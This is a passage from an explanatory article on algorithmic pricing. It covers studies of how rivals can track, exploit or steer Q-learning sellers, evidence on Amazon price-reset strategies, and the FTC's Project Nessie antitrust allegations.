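When γ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because γ also affects how fast the program learns. Once a Q-value has settled, the latest profit has a relative weight of about α(1 − γ). With α = 0.15, this is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 and 0.15 at γ = 0, so a myopic seller reacts 20 times as strongly to each new result. Changing only γ therefore also changes the effective speed of learning, which makes it harder to attribute the result to patience alone.

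The operator of a marketplace can try to push prices down. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) simulated a platform that shows Q-learning sellers to more customers when the sellers cut their prices. The policy could benefit consumers considerably, but its simplest versions were not always enough when the algorithms valued the future highly, presumably because a patient seller gives less weight to the extra sales it would make right away.

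### Tracking a learner that ignores the future

Calvano and colleagues left open whether a rival could exploit Q-learners while they are still learning. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, answered this for a much simpler learner with no state and no discount factor, like the blind learner of 1996. Their learner has a learning rate of 0.05 and explores little because its temperature is only 0.01.

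The rival knows the payoffs, the update rule, the learning rate and the initial Q-values, and she sees every action, so she can keep an exact copy of the learner's Q-values. She doesn't need to know how patient the learner is, because its update has no discount factor γ. The discount factor of 0.8 in the experiments applies only to the rival's own future payoffs.

Like Brafman and Tennenholtz's teacher, the rival then treats these Q-values as the state of a decision process. Arslantas and colleagues divided the range of each Q-value into 100 intervals in most of their experiments. They proved that this rounding can distort the value of her plan by at most an amount proportional to the largest rounding error. This bound grows with the cube of her own horizon. It is also looser when the learner explores less, because a tiny difference between Q-values can then reverse the learner's choice.

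This guarantee is too weak to be useful at the tested settings. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it allows an error of about 177, although no plan could earn more than 5 in total. The evidence that the method works comes from the simulations.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these learners cooperated 95% of the time because they had failed to learn that defecting pays more. Deterrence played no part, since neither had any memory with which to punish the other. When the strategic rival replaced one of them, she led the remaining learner to cooperate while she defected. Cooperation fell to 60%, and her discounted average payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205.

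Suppose a learner facing Brafman and Tennenholtz's payoffs ignores the future completely, has a small learning rate and hardly explores. If the rival defects whenever the learner is about to defect, the learner's Q-value for defecting settles near −6. The learner keeps cooperating as long as its Q-value for cooperating is higher than that, so the rival can defect in almost 16 of every 23 rounds while the learner cooperates. An extremely patient learner would accept the same terms under threat of permanent punishment.

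A rival who plans ahead can also help the learners. In a game with two learners and a rival who shared their interests, everyone's average payoff rose from 0.159 to 0.240 when she planned ahead instead of using Q-learning. When her interests opposed theirs, the same change lowered the learners' average from 0.147 to 0.081. Arslantas and colleagues suggest that the risk of exploitation could discourage firms from using simple Q-learners in the hope of tacit collusion.

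### Tracking a patient learner

Calvano and colleagues' sellers would be much harder for a rival to track, because the rival would need to know their discount factor, γ, to keep an accurate copy. Suppose a seller with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.15 earns 1 each round and always returns to the same state, while the rival assumes γ = 0.9. The seller and the rival's copy both start with a Q-value of zero.

| Number of updates | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
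|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's Q-value | 1.45 | 10.6 | 20.0 |
| Rival's tracked Q-value | 1.40 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

The copy's estimates look accurate at first but end up at half the true value. Calvano and colleagues initially set each Q-value to the average profit against random prices, divided by 1 − γ. With those initial values, the copy would be wrong from the start, because a rival who assumed γ = 0.9 would begin with estimates half the seller's.

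A wrong Q-value doesn't always produce a wrong prediction, because the seller's choice depends on the ranking of its Q-values. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's game, one round of punishment deters defection at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, so the prediction after learning has finished is cooperation in either case. The predictions are more likely to differ if a patience threshold lies between the true γ and the assumed one. They can also differ during learning, because the ranking may change earlier under one γ than under the other.

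The rival could use these differences to estimate γ by running several copies with different discount factors and dropping those that keep predicting the wrong price. Arslantas and colleagues did not test this. She would also need to know the seller's costs to calculate its profits, and she would have to plan around 3,375 Q-values instead of two, which is far too many for a grid.

### Mapping a seller that has stopped learning

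If the seller has finished learning, a rival can ignore its Q-values and record how it responds to prices. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, trained Q-learning sellers against other Q-learners of the same kind, froze their strategies, and then put each in a market with an attacker. The attacker did not know the seller's strategy at the start, and her method never uses the seller's discount factor.

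Each firm could charge 25 different prices, so there were 625 possible price pairs. A frozen seller always responds to the same pair with the same next price. The attacker varies her own price until she has seen the response to every pair she can reach. When she has tried all her prices at the current pair, she takes the shortest known route to a pair where she hasn't. She then uses the recorded responses to find the repeating sequence of prices that earns her the most per round, and moves the market into it.

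Mapping took at most 1,753 rounds. Against the seller based on Calvano and colleagues' design, it took at most 1,562, or about five and a half days if prices change every five minutes. The original sellers needed an average of 850,000 rounds to finish learning at mid-range settings, or eight years at the same pace.

The table gives average profits per round, with the Q-learning seller's profit first. The three sellers came from earlier studies, and each market had a different model of customer demand.

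| Seller's design | Its γ | Against another Q-learner | Against an attacker maximising her own profit | Against an attacker seeking equal profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.9 | 0.002, 0.003 | 0, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.95 | 0.091, 0.091 | 0, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

In the first market, all customers buy from the cheaper firm. The attacker got the seller to set high prices and then charged slightly less, so the seller sold nothing. In the third market, customers are less sensitive to price, and the seller kept most of its profit.

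The third result is surprising because Calvano and colleagues had concluded that there was very little scope for exploiting their algorithms after training, however clever the opponent. They had found that each program's profit was usually within 0.5% of the most it could earn against the other. The frozen seller may have been poorly trained. With 25 prices it had 15,625 Q-values to learn instead of 3,375, but Rocher and colleagues kept the original exploration schedule and stopped training after a million rounds. Random exploration would then update each Q-value only four or five times. Calvano and colleagues regarded four as barely enough, and the figure in their main experiment was about 20.

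The attacker's patience may also matter. Calvano and colleagues' calculation discounts future profits with a discount factor of 0.95, while Rocher and colleagues' attacker maximises her long-run average profit. She would therefore accept a long period of unprofitable prices to reach a better sequence.

An attacker who takes too much gives the other firm a reason to retrain its program or switch it off. When Rocher and colleagues let the two sides retrain and attack repeatedly in the first market, both eventually earned almost nothing, so they also tested an attacker who seeks high profits shared equally between the two firms, which they call *adversarial collusion*. In two of the three markets, this earned the firms about as much on average as two Q-learners had earned together. The attacker achieved this alone, against a program that was no longer adapting.

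She could also make the attack less noticeable by keeping the seller's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. Under that limit, she still earned 0.360 against the seller based on Calvano and colleagues' design. The seller's owner might still notice that a competitor was earning much more.

The attack works only while the seller stays frozen. Once it starts learning again, the attacker's map goes out of date, and she can predict the changes only if she knows how it learns, including its γ. Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker who arrives during training could instead set her own prices so that the seller learns to charge high ones, but they didn't test this.

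Algorithms can steer human competitors too. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) describes laboratory experiments in which an extortion algorithm pushed its human rival to collude in a two-firm market. Social welfare declined as the game went on.

### Price increases that draw competitors upward

The best field evidence comes from Amazon, where several sellers often offer the same product. Most purchases go to a featured offer, usually one of the cheapest. A single patient buyer can mislead a learning seller by refusing to buy, but individual shoppers on Amazon have little influence, and the sellers watch each other.

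Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data from a company that adjusts prices for Amazon sellers. The data include more than a billion notices of price changes between 2018 and 2020. Most of the pricing programs undercut the cheapest serious competitor by a small amount until the price reaches a minimum set by the seller. Sellers who started using these tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

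Two undercutting programs quickly drive each other down to their minimum prices. To avoid this, pricing companies offer "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price back to a high level, some of them at night, when few people are shopping. A competitor's undercutting program then raises its price to just below the new one. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

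Sellers may choose resetting for products that already face tough competition, so comparing products with and without it could be misleading. Musolff instead compared days when a scheduled reset went through with days when it failed because the company's system was overloaded. When the reset went through, the seller's own price was 7.7% higher and competitors' prices were 1.2% higher. The overloads came mostly from activity on unrelated products, so this is good evidence that the resets caused competitors to raise their prices.

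Musolff also modelled a market with one resetting seller and one undercutting seller. In an example where the product costs nothing to make and demand is 20 minus the price, a monopolist would charge 10. The resetting seller does best by jumping to 16 and letting the price fall to 4 before the next jump. The price averages 10 on the way down, and the two sellers together earn 88% of the monopoly profit. The resetting seller earns less than its competitor because it loses sales each time it raises its price first. It gives up some immediate profit to get a better response, like a teacher who accepts a bad round in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

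But the undercutting program doesn't learn from this. It follows the same rule before and after the reset and has no Q-values or discount factor, so it resembles Rocher and colleagues' frozen seller more than a Q-learner. If anyone learns, it is probably the person who chooses the rule and its price limits. A seller might raise its minimum price because it saw a competitor's resets or because its costs rose, and an observer who sees only prices can't tell which.

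To show that one algorithm had taught another, a researcher would need evidence that the second responded differently to the same prices after repeated resets, without anyone having changed its settings. Even then, the researcher couldn't infer its discount factor, γ, from the data alone. Musolff found that price cycles were relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

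### Legal action over prices that rivals follow

In an antitrust case against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that the company used an algorithm code-named Project Nessie to predict which price increases other online stores would match, and then raised those prices. Washington Monthly reports the FTC's claim that Nessie generated over $1 billion in profit between 2016 and 2018. According to the FTC, Amazon paused Nessie during the holiday season and Prime Day for fear that customers or journalists would notice.

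Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had not identified any harm to consumers, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon anti-trust suit won’t be heard until late 2026*. In December 2025, both sides asked to delay the trial by seven weeks, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. A February 2026 dispute over deleted messages concerned other rules that allegedly kept prices high across online stores. PYMNTS reports that a court has allowed another case against Amazon that draws on the Nessie allegation to proceed.

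Even if the FTC is right about Nessie, Amazon only had to predict when its competitors' algorithms would follow its price increases. It didn't have to change how those algorithms learned or know how patient they were.

It is unclear whether competition law covers a firm that steers its rivals without their agreement. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that one firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices for consumers even if nobody colludes. Rocher and colleagues think adversarial collusion may fall outside current law. European courts give firms considerable freedom to set prices on their own, and US Justice Department officials have suggested that algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement. In Europe, adversarial collusion might count as a "concerted practice" if the manipulated firm knew about the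 manipulation.

Rocher and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume it unlawful to program an algorithm to maximise profits shared with competitors, unless the firm can justify doing so. This rule wouldn't cover an attacker who maximises only her own profit, although that strategy earned her more in all three of their two-firm markets.
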